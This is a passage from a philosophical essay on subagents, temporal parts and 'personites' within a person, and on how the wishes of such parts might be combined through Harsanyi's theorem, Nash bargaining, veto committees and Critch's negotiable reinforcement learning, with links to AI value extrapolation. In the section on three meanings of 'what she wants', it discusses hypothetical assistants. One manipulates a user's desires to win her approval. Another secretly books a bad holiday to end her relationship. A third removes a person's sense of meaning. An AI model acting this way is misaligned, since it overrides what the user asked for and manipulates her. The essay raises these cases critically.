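Defenders of subagents point to conflicts in which both sides seem active at once. A tired man sits up until two because going to bed will bring tomorrow closer, but he also wants to be asleep so that tomorrow goes well, and he can feel both pulls at the same time. Critics can accept this, because exerting a pull is much easier than planning. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appears, and the critics seem right that nobody has good evidence of several parts of one person planning at the same time.

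If drives don't plan, it is still useful to describe them as having goals, roughly as it is with a very simple animal, but they become harder to count. The woman's silence in meetings and her dread of parties might come from two subagents, or from one process acting on a single belief about ridicule. Counting how many of her drives gained from a decision requires knowing which is true, and brain science doesn't currently offer a way to find out.

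### An agent made of agents

Some philosophers would reject all these candidates because they think nothing can be an agent while it is part of a larger agent. Roelofs argues in *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge* (2017) that a whole and its parts can be agents at the same time.

The argument uses an imaginary couple of the next century, Alfie and Bettie, who are "hyper-married". Implants connect their brains and let each move the other's body and revise the other's thoughts. They share their evidence and their ultimate reasons for acting. They no longer need to think of themselves as "I", because "we" is enough, and each regards the two bodies much as other people regard their arms. The pair is now an agent, and the philosopher Carol Rovane, who identifies an agent by the point of view from which it reasons and acts, would say that it is the only agent left.

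Roelofs replies that having a single point of view is a matter of degree. Signals through the implants may be slower and less reliable than signals within a brain, so the thoughts in Alfie's head remain more closely connected to one another than to those in Bettie's. If Alfie values speed and Bettie values certainty, he may jump to a mistaken conclusion while she is still checking, and each may try to move a body that the other is holding still. Such a struggle is easiest to explain if two agents inside the pair have reached different conclusions.

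One could still adopt a maximality rule, which counts only the largest of several overlapping agents as an agent. Ordinary speech seems to follow this rule, but Roelofs objects that it would settle a question about how our minds work by appealing to how we talk. If a subsystem did everything an agent does, it would be strange to deny that it was an agent merely because it was part of a larger one. Rovane could answer that we use the concept of an agent to pick out those we can talk to and bargain with, and nobody can talk to Alfie without involving Bettie. Roelofs accepts this but adds that we also use the concept to explain behaviour, and the smaller agents are useful for that purpose.

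This argument removes a reason for being certain that we contain no other agents, but it does not show that we do contain any. That depends on which processes in a brain are more tightly connected to one another than to the rest. Liver cells are not candidates, but Roelofs suggests the hemispheres of split-brain patients as a promising case, along with the fast and slow systems that some psychologists use to explain human judgement. Of those two systems, probably only the slow one could reason.

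A part can also be an agent without having interests that diverge from those of the whole. Alfie and Bettie disagree about what to do, but Roelofs stipulates that the same ultimate reasons apply to both. If the agents in a person's head were like that, a wise choice for the person would be a wise choice for each of them, and they would disagree only about which choice was wise. To establish a conflict of interests, one would have to show that some parts can be made worse off by what benefits the person.

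### Parts that last for a few years

Such parts are easier to find if we divide a person by time. According to perdurantism, a person extends through time as a road extends through space. One part of her exists only in her twenties, and another exists only this week. In *Are My Temporal Parts Agents?*, Dietz (2018) considers whether such parts act and have reasons of their own.

In his main argument, Dietz compares five years of a woman's adult life with an imagined "mirror person" who comes into existence exactly like her at the start of those years, leads an identical life and is annihilated at the end. The mirror person is plainly an agent. The five-year part of the woman is just like the mirror person in itself, and differs only in what comes before and after it. A maximality rule would deny that the part is an agent because it belongs to something bigger. Dietz replies that we could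 define a word for being exactly like an agent except for the rule, and asks why the rule should make any moral difference. He does set a lower limit on how short a part can be, since deliberation takes time and a part that lasts for an instant can't do any.

He adds some everyday considerations. If you travelled back in time and met your younger self, the two of you could play a two-player card game. People working on a long project sometimes feel they owe it to their past selves to finish. In an example of Derek Parfit's, a young Russian nobleman signs away the land he will inherit and makes his wife promise never to let him revoke the document. Years later, having lost his ideals, he asks her to let him revoke it. She may feel that the man who could release her from the promise no longer exists. These examples show how natural it is to think of a person's earlier and later selves as separate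 agents, but perdurantists and their opponents can describe the examples equally well, and none of them requires a second agent.

If temporal parts are agents, their interests can differ from the person's. A woman who gives up her evenings now for a reward in ten years will be there to enjoy it, but her present five-year part gives up the same evenings and ends before the reward arrives. Dietz concludes that the part has less reason than the woman to make the sacrifice. He thinks this might explain some temptation. Someone who can't bring herself to save for retirement may be identifying with a part of her that ends before she retires, and for that part spending the money is sensible.

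One way to resolve the conflict between a person and her temporal parts is to agree with Parfit that identity isn't what matters. On his view, my reason to care about a future person depends on how closely her psychology is connected with mine now, whether or not she is me. A woman and her present temporal parts have the same thoughts and memories at this moment, so they have the same psychological connections to future people and the same reasons to care about them. This solution works only for people who can believe that it makes no difference in itself whether a future pleasure will be theirs.

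### The personite problem

Mark Johnston and Eric Olson turned the same idea into a moral objection. Johnston calls these shorter-lived, person-like things "personites", and Olson calls them "subpeople". Kaiserman, in *Stage Theory and the Personite Problem* (2019), sets out Johnston's argument that they matter morally:

1. Anything that is a person, in any possible situation, has moral status.
2. If two things are exactly alike in themselves, either both have moral status or neither does.
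3. For every personite, there could be a person exactly like it.
4. So every personite has moral status.

The third step relies on the thought behind the mirror person. Somebody could come into existence fully formed, and anybody could die suddenly tomorrow.

In Johnston's example, a man called Mark learns Hungarian for a holiday in Budapest. Suppose he studies from January to June 2027, hates it, and then has a wonderful August talking to the locals. The holiday more than makes up for the studying for Mark, but one of his personites began when he was born and ends on 30 June 2027, so it goes through the studying and never gets the holiday. If that personite has moral status, Mark has made it suffer for somebody else's benefit without its consent. Punishment also raises a difficulty, because a personite that begins after a crime serves the sentence without having done anything wrong.

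There would be a great many victims. If we count only personites that begin and end with whole days, a person who lives for *n* days has n(n+1)/2 − 1 of them, because every unbroken run of days counts except the entire life. A life of 80 years, or 29,220 days, contains about 427 million. Johnston excludes those too short to show a developing personality, but millions remain.

Most people will think something has gone wrong here, and philosophers have tried several repairs. Kaiserman recommends stage theory, on which the word "person" refers to a momentary stage and not to the whole series of stages. On this view, "Mark will enjoy August" is true because a later stage, suitably connected to the present one, enjoys it. A personite is a series, and no series is exactly like a single stage, so the third step of Johnston's argument fails. But Noonan (2022) argues that a reworked version of the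 argument threatens stage theory too. Giving up temporal parts may not help either. *Are personites a problem for endurantists?* (2020) notes that some philosophers who reject temporal parts still accept shorter-lived things that coincide with a person for a while, and personites come back in that form.

Montminy and Russo (2024), in *On the Moral Problems Raised by the Existence of Personites*, accept that personites exist but deny that they go uncompensated. They hold that stages are the primary things that suffer or receive rewards, and that persons and personites do so only derivatively. The personite that ends in June has stages with the right psychological connections to the happy stages in August, so it can count as something that will be compensated, even though it will no longer exist by then. Its last stages wanted the holiday to happen, and the holiday did happen. *Worm-theoretic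 Persistence and Temporal Predication*, an undated manuscript, makes a similar argument about a man called Andrew, born in 1984, and "Andrew-minus", the part of him that ends with graduate school.

Noonan (2025), in *The personite problem remains*, objects that he makes his seven-year-old daughter do her homework so that she will have a good job at 21. The personite that ends on her eighth birthday does the homework too, but a seven-year-old may have no wishes about her career for the job to satisfy. His dog is on a diet that she hates, and she surely has no wish to be slimmer in old age. *More Temporal Properties, More Temporal Problems* (Soriani and Tullio 2026) raises a different objection, using a case in which Mark splits into two people, one of whom goes on holiday to Budapest while the other stays at home, and then the two merge. Montminy and Russo's rule seems to connect the merged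 Mark to the holiday by two separate routes, so it might count one holiday, or one prison sentence, twice. A stricter rule about psychological connection would prevent this, but it might also exclude the personites that existed only during the language course, which were the ones that needed compensation.

Noonan's examples weaken the reply more than the merging case does, because homework is ordinary. They also suggest that compensation depends on what a part can want, and a cell or a partly developed drive may be able to want even less than a seven-year-old can.

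An adviser who considers the whole of Mark's life will usually tell him to learn the language. This is awkward for extrapolation because, if we measure a personite's interests by the pleasures and pains within its own lifespan, the advice is bad for the personite that ends in June. Skipping class would be good for that personite but bad for the one that begins on 1 July, which would spend August unable to order lunch. No choice Mark could make is best for both.

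## How the wishes of parts are combined into the wishes of a person

When no choice is best for every part of a person, something has to settle which parts get their way. In Kulveit and Hadshar's toy model, a mechanism called Σ does this by turning what the parts want into action, but the model doesn't specify how Σ works. Economists and game theorists have studied several ways of combining the wishes of different people, and three are easy to apply to parts: adding the wishes up, finding a fair bargain, and giving every part a veto. These methods can lead to different choices even when the parts and the facts are the same.

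Suppose a woman has a modest job that leaves her evenings free. Part A is her ambition, part B is her wish for financial security and part C is her wish to paint. She has two job offers. Plan X is a 70-hour week at a large law firm, and plan Y is a job at a smaller firm that gives her Fridays off. The numbers below are scores for how well each part does. For now, assume that a point means the same for all three parts.

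| | A (ambition) | B (security) | C (painting) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present job | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Plan X | 10 | 9 | 2 | 21 |
| Plan Y | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 19.5 |

All three parts do better under Y than in the present job. A and B do even better under X, but C loses more than half of what it has.

### Adding up

The simplest rule multiplies each part's score by a weight and adds the results:

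W = a·u(A) + b·u(B) + c·u(C).

With equal weights the woman takes the job at the large firm, and C is worse off. If A and B keep a weight of 1 and C has a weight of *c*, X scores 19 + 2c and Y scores 14 + 5.5c, so Y wins once *c* exceeds 5/3.5, or about 1.43. A fairly small change in the weights decides whether C gains half a point or loses three points.

The best-known argument for adding comes from the economist John Harsanyi. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi 1955) makes two kinds of assumption. The first is that each individual, and the group or whoever judges on its behalf, follows expected utility theory. This means that we can give every outcome a number, called its utility, so that the better of two gambles is always the one with the higher average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. The second is a Pareto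 condition. In its modern form, if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, and better for someone, then it is better overall. Harsanyi proved that the overall ranking must then follow a weighted sum of the individual utilities, although he did not assume that utilities should be added across individuals.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain where the addition comes from with an example about sharing out fruit. The same reasoning works for a person with one part that wants coffee and another that wants music. Consider two gambles on the toss of a coin. In the first, she gets either both or neither. In the second, she gets either coffee alone or music alone. Each part has a 50 per cent chance of getting its wish in both gambles, so neither part has a reason to prefer one gamble, and by the Pareto condition the person shouldn't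 either. If having neither is worth zero, then

½V(both) = ½V(coffee) + ½V(music),

and the value of having both is the sum of the two separate values.

She might still prefer the second gamble because it guarantees that one part of her gets something. But then she should also prefer it if its chances were slightly worse, say 49 per cent for each part and 2 per cent for neither. Each part would then do better with the first gamble, so she would be choosing against both. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about how an AI should combine people's wishes, uses this kind of argument against adding a separate term for equality. The argument is persuasive if all that matters is what each part can expect before the coin lands. Someone who also cares how the parts compare afterwards can reject the Pareto condition for gambles and keep it for outcomes that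 are certain.

Harsanyi's original proof also relied on an unstated assumption that any outcome for one individual can go with any outcome for another. This fails for some parts of a person, since her heart can't stay healthy for long after her lungs fail. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk don't think this matters for ethics, which can consider cases that are merely logically possible. The theorem can be proved without this assumption, but then the weights may not be unique. If two neighbouring muscle cells always do well or badly together, only their combined weight affects any choice, so no choice could reveal how that weight is divided between them.

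The theorem guarantees that weights exist but doesn't determine them. The 1955 version used a weaker Pareto condition, which covered only cases where everyone is indifferent, so it allowed weights of zero or less. A part's gain could then count for nothing, or even count against a plan. The modern condition makes every weight positive, but a part with a weight of 0.001 would still almost never affect a decision.

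Even "equal weights" is ambiguous, because the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary. If we record C's scores in tenths of a point, they become 50, 20 and 55. Adding them to the others with equal weights gives 39 for X and 69 for Y, so the woman now takes the job at the smaller firm, although nothing about her has changed. Mononen points out in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that, in general, Harsanyi's theorem provides no way to separate an individual's weight from the individual's utility. He shows that we can often identify both for people who depart from expected utility theory, but that means giving up one of the assumptions that justified adding.

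Equal weights have a meaning only if we can compare a point for C with a point for A. The woman can perhaps do this for her ambition and her painting, since she knows what it is like to satisfy each of them. It is much harder to see how anyone could compare either of them with a liver cell. Harsanyi replied to such doubts that people who satisfy his assumptions act as if they made these comparisons, even if no fact supports them. On the scale in the table, a woman who chooses X acts as if C's weight were at most 1.43, but this doesn't show that she gave C the weight it deserved.

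Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) recall that the economist Amartya Sen thought Harsanyi's theorems hardly relevant to social ethics, because utilities in Harsanyi's sense represent preferences between gambles and may not be proportional to well-being. Suppose the scores in the table measure well-being, and each part's utility is the square root of its score. A gain then counts for more when a part has little. With equal weights, X now totals about 7.58 and Y about 7.64, so Y has the higher total. Harsanyi's theorem allows either the square roots or the original scores to be used as utilities.

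### Bargaining from a baseline

None of these sums takes account of how the parts were doing beforehand. The mathematician John Nash made the starting point central. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two people should expect from a deal if they were both rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He measured each person's gain from what would happen if they failed to agree. The solution is the deal that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. For three parts with starting points d(A), d(B) and d(C), it maximises

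(u(A) − d(A)) × (u(B) − d(B)) × (u(C) − d(C)),

and considers only options in which nobody loses.

If the woman's present job is the starting point, Y gives gains of 2, 2 and 0.5, with a product of 2. X would lower C's score by three points, so it is not an acceptable bargain however much A and B gain. Recording C's scores in tenths would multiply every product by ten but would not change the choice, so this rule avoids the problem of units.

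Nash derived the product from a few conditions. No other available deal should be better for both people than the chosen one. If the situation is symmetrical, they should gain equally. Removing deals they wouldn't have chosen should not change the one they choose. The two utilities can be rescaled so that the deal with the largest product gives each person a gain of exactly 1. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between that deal and the first one would have a larger product. The available deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set with the same limit of 2 on the total. In that set, the first two conditions select a gain of 1 each. Removing the added deals leaves this one available, so by the third condition it is still the solution.

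Maximizing the product of the gains often lowers the total to help whoever is gaining least. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter a few belongings. Bill values a ball at 2 and Jack values it at 1, but Jack gets it under the solution. If Bill kept the ball, he would gain 14 from the whole exchange and Jack would gain 4. Giving it to Jack changes their gains to 12 and 5, so the total falls from 18 to 17 while the product rises from 56 to 60.

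C did well out of bargaining because it started at 5. Suppose instead that the woman already works long hours and has almost stopped painting, so that the parts start at (6, 6, 1). X then gives gains of 4, 3 and 1, with a product of 12, and Y gives gains of 1, 1 and 4.5, with a product of 4.5. If she has to choose one plan or the other, bargaining selects X, which benefits all three parts. C ends with a score of 2, which is an improvement on 1 but would have been a heavy loss from 5. Under bargaining, then, whether X serves C depends on how badly C was already doing, rather than on the weights, as it did under adding.

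Nash's theory also allows lotteries, which make the result less extreme. From (6, 6, 1), the largest product comes from a lottery with about a 72 per cent chance of X and a 28 per cent chance of Y, which gives C an expected score of about 3. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that different conditions lead to a different unique solution for two people, in which each gets the same fraction of the most they could gain. Three parts can't always get exactly equal fractions, but raising the smallest fraction as far as possible would make the chance of X about 49 per cent and C's expected score about 3.8. How well a part does can therefore also depend on which idea of a fair bargain someone prefers.

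These lotteries conflict with Harsanyi's assumptions. Someone who maximises a weighted sum never strictly prefers a lottery between X and Y to both plans, because the lottery's score is an average of the two plans' scores. A commenter on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* gave an example in which one agent wants 90 per cent of the universe turned into paperclips and another wants the same amount turned into staples. If they fight, each has a 30 per cent chance of success. Choosing either outcome for certain would cut the other agent's chance from 30 per cent to zero, while a fair lottery would raise both chances to 50 per cent. An AI that promised to leave neither agent worse off than if they fought would have to prefer the lottery, so it couldn't follow expected utility theory.

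Two parties could toss a coin first and then build an AI that served only the winner. Each would have an even chance beforehand, and the AI would satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions afterwards. But the loser would then have a strong reason to back out. A person with two ambitions that each need nearly her whole life has much the same problem, because if she tosses a coin in her twenties, she will still have the ambition that lost.

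Other commenters objected to giving the starting point so much weight. A man who has kidnapped and enslaved someone is worse off if his victim goes free, so a promise to make nobody worse off would protect him. Some parts of a person have similar power over the rest. After ten years of heroin use, a man's craving may control most of what he does. Almost any recovery would reduce that control, so bargaining from that baseline would keep him addicted.

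One reply was that the promise matters because anyone who expects to lose may try to stop the project. That is a reason to satisfy those who can interfere. It applies to a craving that can send a man back to his dealer, but not to his liver cells, which can't obstruct the plan even if it would harm them.

Failure to agree also has no clear meaning inside one person. Nash assumed that neither bargainer could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. If Bill and Jack don't agree, each can go home with his own belongings, but the woman's ambition and her wish to paint have to share the same hours and body whether they agree or not. We could take as the starting point her present life, a life of constant indecision, or the life she would lead if her strongest drive won. Each choice gives C a different amount to lose.

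### A veto for every part

A committee in which each member can veto a change can combine its members' wishes without weights or lotteries. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) uses such a committee to explain a pattern of choice that looks irrational at first. Someone won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. If she were indifferent, a penny would be enough to persuade her to swap, but she prefers to keep whichever she has. Economists call such preferences incomplete because they don't rank every pair of options.

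No single utility function describes this pattern, but two subagents can. One wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and the person changes pizza only if neither would be worse off. Both would accept a pizza with both toppings. Each subagent has a veto in the sense that she doesn't make a change that is worse by that subagent's preferences, and nothing in her head has to cast a vote for this to be true.

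The committee starting from (5, 5, 5) accepts Y and rejects X, as bargaining did. But if the woman had already taken the job at the large firm when her parts were given a veto, A and B would block a move to Y, because they would lose by it, and C would remain at 2. If the parts start at (6, 6, 1), all three accept whichever offer comes first. After that, A and B block any move from X to Y, and C blocks any move from Y to X. C therefore ends up with 2 or 5.5 depending on which firm happens to write to her first.

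Wentworth sees this dependence on history as a reason to use the model. A person might prefer New York to Boston when she has come from Washington, and Boston to New York when she has come from Philadelphia. A market of traders behaves similarly, because earlier trades change who has the money and therefore what the market will buy. He suggested that people might behave more like a committee than like a single agent with a single goal.

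He also gave a way to count the subagents that a pattern of choice requires. Each subagent has a scale that ranks the options, and the person moves from one option to another exactly when the second is at least as high on every scale and higher on at least one. The smallest number of scales that reproduces the person's choices is called the order dimension. It is finite when the number of options is finite, but may be infinite otherwise.

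The order dimension is the smallest number of subagents that could explain a person's choices. For the woman's three jobs it is two. A and B both rank X first, Y second and the present job last, so one subagent can represent them both, and C needs another. Nobody could discover her third part by watching her choose between these jobs, so the order dimension may be well below the number of parts with something at stake. It may also suggest parts that don't exist, since she might refuse to swap pizzas because she can't be bothered to think about it.

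In practice, few parts could veto every decision. A commenter on the essay suggested that a person looks like a unanimous committee only if we ignore the subagents that don't care about a decision and those too weak to affect it. For example, a fear of flying can be strong enough to keep someone from going on holiday, but a skin cell can't stop the person from sunbathing, even if the sunburn would kill it.

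### Three meanings of "what she wants"

Someone who promises to do what the woman wants has to decide what counts as her wishes. In *The self-unalignment problem*, Kulveit and Hadshar list three possibilities: the result of her present way of combining her parts' wishes, the wishes of the individual parts, or the result of a Pareto-optimal way of combining those wishes.

If the woman's present Σ adds with equal weights, then under the first reading she should take the job at the large firm. The second reading gives no single answer, because A and B favour X while C favours Y. The third rules out staying where she is, since Y is better for every part, but it leaves both X and Y open. Both are Pareto-optimal, because moving from either one to the other harms at least one part.

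An AI that follows the output of the present process can neglect the parts that do badly in it, much as a government can neglect people who lose every vote. Kulveit and Hadshar also worry that a capable AI would learn how the process works and then interfere with it. In their example, someone asks an assistant to help her be more productive at work, and the assistant could do this by making her stop caring about friends, family, sport and art. Similarly, an assistant that wanted the woman's full approval for X could weaken her wish to paint. She would then agree wholeheartedly, but her approval would no longer be evidence that X had been good for C.

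An AI can instead look past the combined wishes and try to satisfy the parts directly, perhaps by replacing the person's own way of weighing them with a better bargain or a longer deliberation. For example, suppose a woman asks an assistant for a nice holiday destination for herself and her partner. The assistant simulates years of her inner dialogue and concludes that she stays with him only because she is afraid of living alone, a fear she could overcome by staying at a friend's place. It decides that she really wants to break up, so it books somewhere horrible in the hope of starting a quarrel.

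Kulveit and Hadshar object that this conflicts with how she currently combines her wishes, and she did ask for a nice holiday. But it is doubtful that the assistant has served her parts either. The part that fears living alone is about to lose both the partner who eased that fear and its influence over her life. The assistant has used a new way of combining the parts (a new Σ), in which that fear counts for less, and has given her no chance to reject it. The assistant would be more honest if it told her what it had inferred and then booked whatever she chose, but it would then be using her present way of combining the parts again.

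### Does every part gain when a mind becomes more unified?

A person in constant conflict with herself wastes a good deal of effort, but becoming more unified doesn't always benefit every part of her. In the job example, if she stops dithering at (5, 5, 5) and commits herself to maximising the equal-weight sum, she becomes perfectly consistent, but C loses three points. C would gain from that kind of unity only if the conflict had lowered its score below 2. If she instead unites around the bargain that leads to Y, all three parts gain.

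Wentworth came to accept a better argument for unity, contrary to his earlier view. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which he co-wrote, argues that a committee with vetoes often misses benefits that its members could gain by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes. The essay's example is two friends sharing a pizza, but the argument also applies to the woman's jobs.

Suppose the woman starts in one of the three jobs at random and is then offered one of the three at random. If each part can veto a move, she moves only from the present job to Y. She has a 2/9 chance of ending in the present job, 3/9 of ending in X and 4/9 of ending in Y. Now suppose C agrees not to block moves from the present job to X if A and B agree not to block moves from X to Y. The chance of ending in X is still 3/9, because the extra moves into it balance the extra moves out, but the chance of ending in the present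 job falls to 1/9 and that of ending in Y rises to 5/9. Every part prefers Y to the present job, so every part's expected score rises, by about 0.22 for A and 0.06 for C. The woman now ranks Y above X and X above the present job, so her preferences are complete and a single utility function can describe them.

The two kinds of move won't always be equally common, and if one is much more common, the agreement might benefit one side at the other's expense. The essay proposes applying each concession only with a certain probability, which the parties choose so that the likelihood of the disputed option stays the same. It presents the argument as a sketch that still needs rigorous treatment, and acknowledges that it can fail if the parties have different beliefs about which offers are coming or can't agree on how to divide the gains.

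The agreement improves each part's prospects at the time of signing, but it may not leave every part better off in the end. If the woman starts in the present job and the large firm makes her an offer, C falls from 5 to 2, whereas with its veto it would have stayed at 5. C would then want to break the agreement. Two friends can hold each other to a deal about pizza, but it isn't clear what would hold the parts of one person to theirs, especially if drives can't plan. The essay allows that a designer or evolution might fix the preferences in advance instead. But evolution favours what helped our ancestors to reproduce, and that needn't include giving each drive a fair share of the benefits.

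The argument also starts with parts that already have vetoes, so none of them can be left out of the deal. The part of the woman that is ambitious and the part that wants to paint might both be satisfied if she gave up sleep, but her heart, which has no veto, could be damaged by the time she is sixty.

A part that joins the agreement may have parts of its own. Suppose C, the wish to paint, consists of a wish to make pictures and a wish to have people admire them. In the present job these score 3 and 2, for C's total of 5. Under Y they score 4.5 and 1, because she paints more but no longer has evenings free to show her work. C's total rises to 5.5, so C accepts Y, although the wish for admiration loses half its score. Kulveit's later post *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) argues that we still lack good mathematics for agents made of agents, and calls for a theory that treats a whole and its parts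 as the same type of thing, so that it applies at every level. Until there is one, a veto for C does not protect the wish for admiration unless that wish has a veto within C.

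## What better information and longer reflection do to the parts

In the job example, only the rule for combining ambition, security and painting changed, but reflection can also change the parts themselves. Yudkowsky's steps were knowing more, thinking longer and becoming more like the person one wishes to be, and people who reflect usually also try to make their values consistent. Any of these steps can strengthen, weaken or end a part.

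### Fears that rest on mistakes

Learning more can strengthen a fear or end it. A man has felt slightly uneasy about a mole on his back for years. When a doctor tells him it looks like a melanoma, he becomes frightened enough to cancel his holiday. Another man has stayed out of the sea since childhood because he believes sharks kill thousands of swimmers a year. He learns that the worldwide number is usually about ten or fewer, and within a few summers he is swimming.

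Facts don't always have this effect. Many people who are terrified of house spiders know the spiders can't hurt them. A statistic about ridicule probably wouldn't have helped the woman who stayed silent in meetings. An extrapolation that added facts without the experiences that make those facts affect how a person feels might leave such a fear unchanged.

*Mental subagent implications for AI Safety*, a forum essay by moridinamael (2021), describes subagents that "evaporate" once a person sees the unexamined belief behind them. It claims that even the belief would in some sense have rejected its own existence if it had had the new information earlier. The claim has some merit, though this is a strange thing to attribute to a belief. The fear of sharks kept the man out of the water so that nothing would eat him. If nothing was going to eat him anyway, the fear does not survive, but its aim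 is still met.

But moridinamael doesn't want an AI to remove every part that would dissolve on hearing the truth. Suppose the AI proved to a woman that her life was meaningless on a cosmic scale, and then burned away the circuits in her brain that gave her a sense of meaning. Even if the proof were correct, the result would be awful. Her sense of meaning may have included a false belief about the cosmos, but it also got her out of bed and made her care about her work. The essay suggests that an AI should gently guide people towards realisations that correct their harmful beliefs. This is kinder to the person, but a fear still ends whether it fades gently or a laser removes it.

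### What a part pays for predicting badly

In Kulveit and Hadshar's toy model, all the parts have the same beliefs about the world. But a part such as a fear of ridicule seems to involve its own predictions, which the rest of the person may not share. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what happens when parties with different beliefs and wishes set up one machine to act for them all. He had people, companies and countries in mind, but the mathematics also applies to parts of a person if they have beliefs and preferences of the right kind.

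His example is a robot that will divide a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Neither cares about the colour, but both prefer the second arrangement because each expects to win what amounts to a bet.

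A robot that added up their utilities with fixed weights could not follow this arrangement. If Alice had between a third and two thirds of the weight, it would halve the cake whatever the colour. If the weights were more unequal, it would favour the same person every time. The bet is possible only if the weights depend on what the robot sees.

Critch's theorem gives the exact form of this dependence. Let w(A) and w(B) be the starting weights of two parties, and let P(A, o) be the probability that A gave in advance to the observations *o* that have since come in. (Strictly, this is their probability given the actions already taken.) A Pareto-optimal policy then chooses whatever maximises

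w(A) × P(A, o) × V(A, o) + w(B) × P(B, o) × V(B, o),

where V(A, o) is how well A expects to do after *o*, judging by A's own beliefs. A party's weight at any moment is therefore its starting weight multiplied by the probability it gave to what actually happened.

The proof relies on the parties being able to choose lotteries between policies, which means that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some fixed weighted sum of the parties' initial expected utilities. A's initial expected utility is an average over the possible observations, weighted by A's own probabilities. The machine's action after seeing *o* affects only the terms for *o*, where A's utility is multiplied by P(A, o). If the parties share their beliefs, this factor is the same for both, so their relative weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Critch and Russell (2017) note in *Servant of Many Masters* that the result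 also holds for more than two parties.

Now take a woman who has just moved to a new city. Part A wants friends and expects each new acquaintance to be friendly with probability 0.8. Part B wants to keep her from getting hurt and gives friendliness a probability of only 0.4. They start with equal weights, and neither changes its mind as it goes along. When the first acquaintance turns out to be friendly, the ratio of A's weight to B's becomes 0.8 to 0.4, or 2 to 1. After five friendly acquaintances it is

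(0.8 ÷ 0.4)⁵ = 2⁵ = 32 to 1.

B now has about 3 per cent of the total weight, so it gets its way only when it has more than 32 times as much at stake as A. If all five people had been unfriendly, the ratio would have been 243 to 1 in B's favour, because A would have given each meeting a probability of 0.2 and B 0.6.

B could sensibly have accepted this arrangement, because it believed the chance of five friendly people in a row was only about 1 per cent, and it expected to do well in most of the other cases. Desai, Critch and Russell, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, specify that the policy is optimal "ex ante", meaning as the parties judge it before the machine acts. A deal that both parts would have accepted on the first day can leave one of them with almost nothing by the end of the month.

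Learning from the mistake doesn't restore what B has lost. If B adopts A's opinion of the neighbours after the fifth meeting, both parts give the same probability to whatever happens next, so the ratio stays at 32 to 1. B would have lost less if it had started revising its opinion after the first meeting, but it would still have lost something because it was wrong at the start.

### Is the bet fair to the part that loses it?

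In *The self-unalignment problem*, Kulveit and Hadshar welcome Critch's theorem as a partial solution but call it "somewhat cruel", because a part's values might disappear just because the part had a worse model of the world. That does seem harsh, since B's mistake about how friendly people were is no evidence that B was wrong to want the woman not to get hurt.

The obvious reply is that B agreed to the bet. It expected to gain, given its own beliefs, and a rule against such bets would have left both parts expecting less. Most people would also say that someone who loses a fair bet has to pay.

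This reply works much better for Alice and Bob than for the parts of a person, because the woman's wariness never agreed to anything. Someone who applies the rule on its behalf has to argue that it would have agreed, and that depends on what we suppose it knew. With its old beliefs, it would have taken the bet, but if it had already known what the neighbours were like, it would have refused because it would have known it would lose. Extrapolation is supposed to tell us what people would want if they knew more, so it is odd to hold a part to a bet it would have accepted only out of ignorance.

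Critch's assumptions also limit what the theorem can justify. He assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees. If Alice knew that Bob had seen things she hadn't, she would want to learn from him, and might even trade some of her weight for the information. Two parts of one woman share many memories, so B might have corrected its pessimism before betting on it. Like Harsanyi's, the theorem does not set the starting weights, so it allows a policy that ignores one party completely. Critch and Russell add that the parties must still be willing to keep the contract after their bets are settled, which was also a difficulty for the woman whose parts gave up their vetoes.

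Nobody has shown that people shift weight among their drives in this way. But Critch suggests that someone who approximately did so would come to favour one set of values because the beliefs that went with it had predicted well, and that this might feel to her like finding the answer to a moral question. The woman in the new city might conclude that caution is a vice, when she has learned only that her neighbours are friendly.

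### What extra thinking time does

Predicting well and working out what one wants both take thought. Kulveit and Hadshar point out that if parts have only limited computation to divide between the two, those whose values are easy to compute have a systematic advantage. Under Critch's rule, they can use more of their computation for predicting, which increases their weight.

Suppose two parts of a man each have ten hours to think before a decision. One wants him to eat sweet things and needs only an hour to work out which option contains the most sugar. The other wants him to be a good friend and needs eight hours to work out what that would involve. The first has nine hours left to predict what will happen, and the second has two.

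Extra computing power doesn't obviously make this worse. If each part gets a hundred hours and the value questions are no harder than before, the sugar part has 99 hours left for prediction and the friendship part has 92, so the sugar part's advantage almost disappears. But longer thought also turns up new options, and each one raises new questions about friendship. If questions about friendship always take up 80 per cent of the available time and questions about sugar take up 10 per cent, the friendship part has 20 hours left and the sugar part has 90, and the gap is proportionally as large as it was.

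Kulveit and Hadshar say that we don't know how different parts would scale, or whether they ought to scale in proportion. They see a similar problem with letting the parts trade in a market, where the natural currency would be the amount of computation spent on each value. Values that need little computation might then get a larger share, or complicated ones might be pushed to become simpler. For example, the man's wish to be a good friend could be reduced to a rule about remembering birthdays.

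### Consistency and small values

People also simplify their values when they have no shortage of computing power. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes how an agent comes to see its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader ones. Ngo, an AI researcher, was mainly interested in how AI systems' values might change, but he took his first examples from people. A child who loves winning games may grow into an adult who wants large achievements. Someone who is bothered by a polluted river, a felled wood and a dead whale may become an environmentalist.

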